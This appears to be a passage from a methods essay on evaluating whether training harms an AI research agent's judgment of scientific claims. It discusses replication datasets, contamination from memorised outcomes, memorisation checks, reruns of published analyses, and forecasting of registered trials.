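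Comparing the same agent before and after training takes fewer claims than estimating its accuracy, because only the answers that change matter. Suppose the test includes 40 failed findings. After training, the agent switches from "no" to "yes" on 15 of them and from "yes" to "no" on three. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. So 40 failed findings can give clear evidence of harm, but not a precise estimate of the agent's accuracy.

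### Outcomes the model may have seen

The SCORE outcomes have been public since April 2026. The Center for Open Science has posted the data and code online, and its press page links to coverage in *Science*, The Guardian and other outlets. A model whose training data ends after that date may identify the failed claims from memory.

This kind of contamination makes an agent look better at judging evidence than it is. It distorts the before-and-after comparison less, because both copies had the same earlier training. If the trained agent endorses more of the failed findings than the saved copy did, training has damaged its judgment, even if both had read the outcomes. If it endorses no more of them, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent might remember the failures in SCORE and still believe equally weak findings that nobody has tested.

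Even with web search turned off, the agent may recall outcomes from its training data. To check for this, a tester can compare its accuracy on outcomes released before and after the training data ended, dating each outcome by when it first appeared anywhere, since a preprint may come out long before the journal article.

Asking a model whether it remembers a study is less reliable. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* pointed out that its memorisation check flagged Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, for a paper released that December. A tester can measure how often such false alarms occur by running the check on papers that appeared after the model's release, since every flag on those papers is a mistake.

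Unpublished outcomes are the safest to test on. The first two rounds of the forecasting challenge used them, and a developer can commission a private set. At the prices given earlier, 40 replications would cost about $148,000 for simple biology experiments and $30,000 for small machine-learning experiments. The developer has to keep both the results and the test logs out of later training data.

### Fields without a replication project

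True nulls are possible in almost any field, and they can reveal an agent that says "yes" to everything. They can't show whether the agent recognises real effects, so the test also needs a few findings that are beyond serious doubt.

Reruns of published analyses offer a partial check. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026), a language model reran the data and code behind 4,452 economics articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A flag this common isn't evidence that a paper's main claim is false. But if specialists sorted the discrepancies by severity, a tester could see whether the trained researcher was less confident in papers with serious errors. This would not test whether it can spot results that arose by chance.

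Raw data can supply answers that don't depend on what researchers chose to report. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on responses from 210 open experiments. A tester could calculate effects from data like these, including comparisons the papers left out, provided the agent had not trained on the same data. The effects would still contain sampling error from the original experiments.

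Forecasting studies that are still running avoids both contamination and selective publication. The agent records a probability and an effect size for each registered trial before any results exist, and the tester later scores the forecasts for every trial that finishes. The tester needs to follow up trials that finish without posting results, because dropping them would bring publication bias back into the test. The main drawback is the wait, which can last years in medicine. A developer should therefore save each version's forecasts, so that it can check, once the results arrive, whether training made the agent's predictions better or worse.
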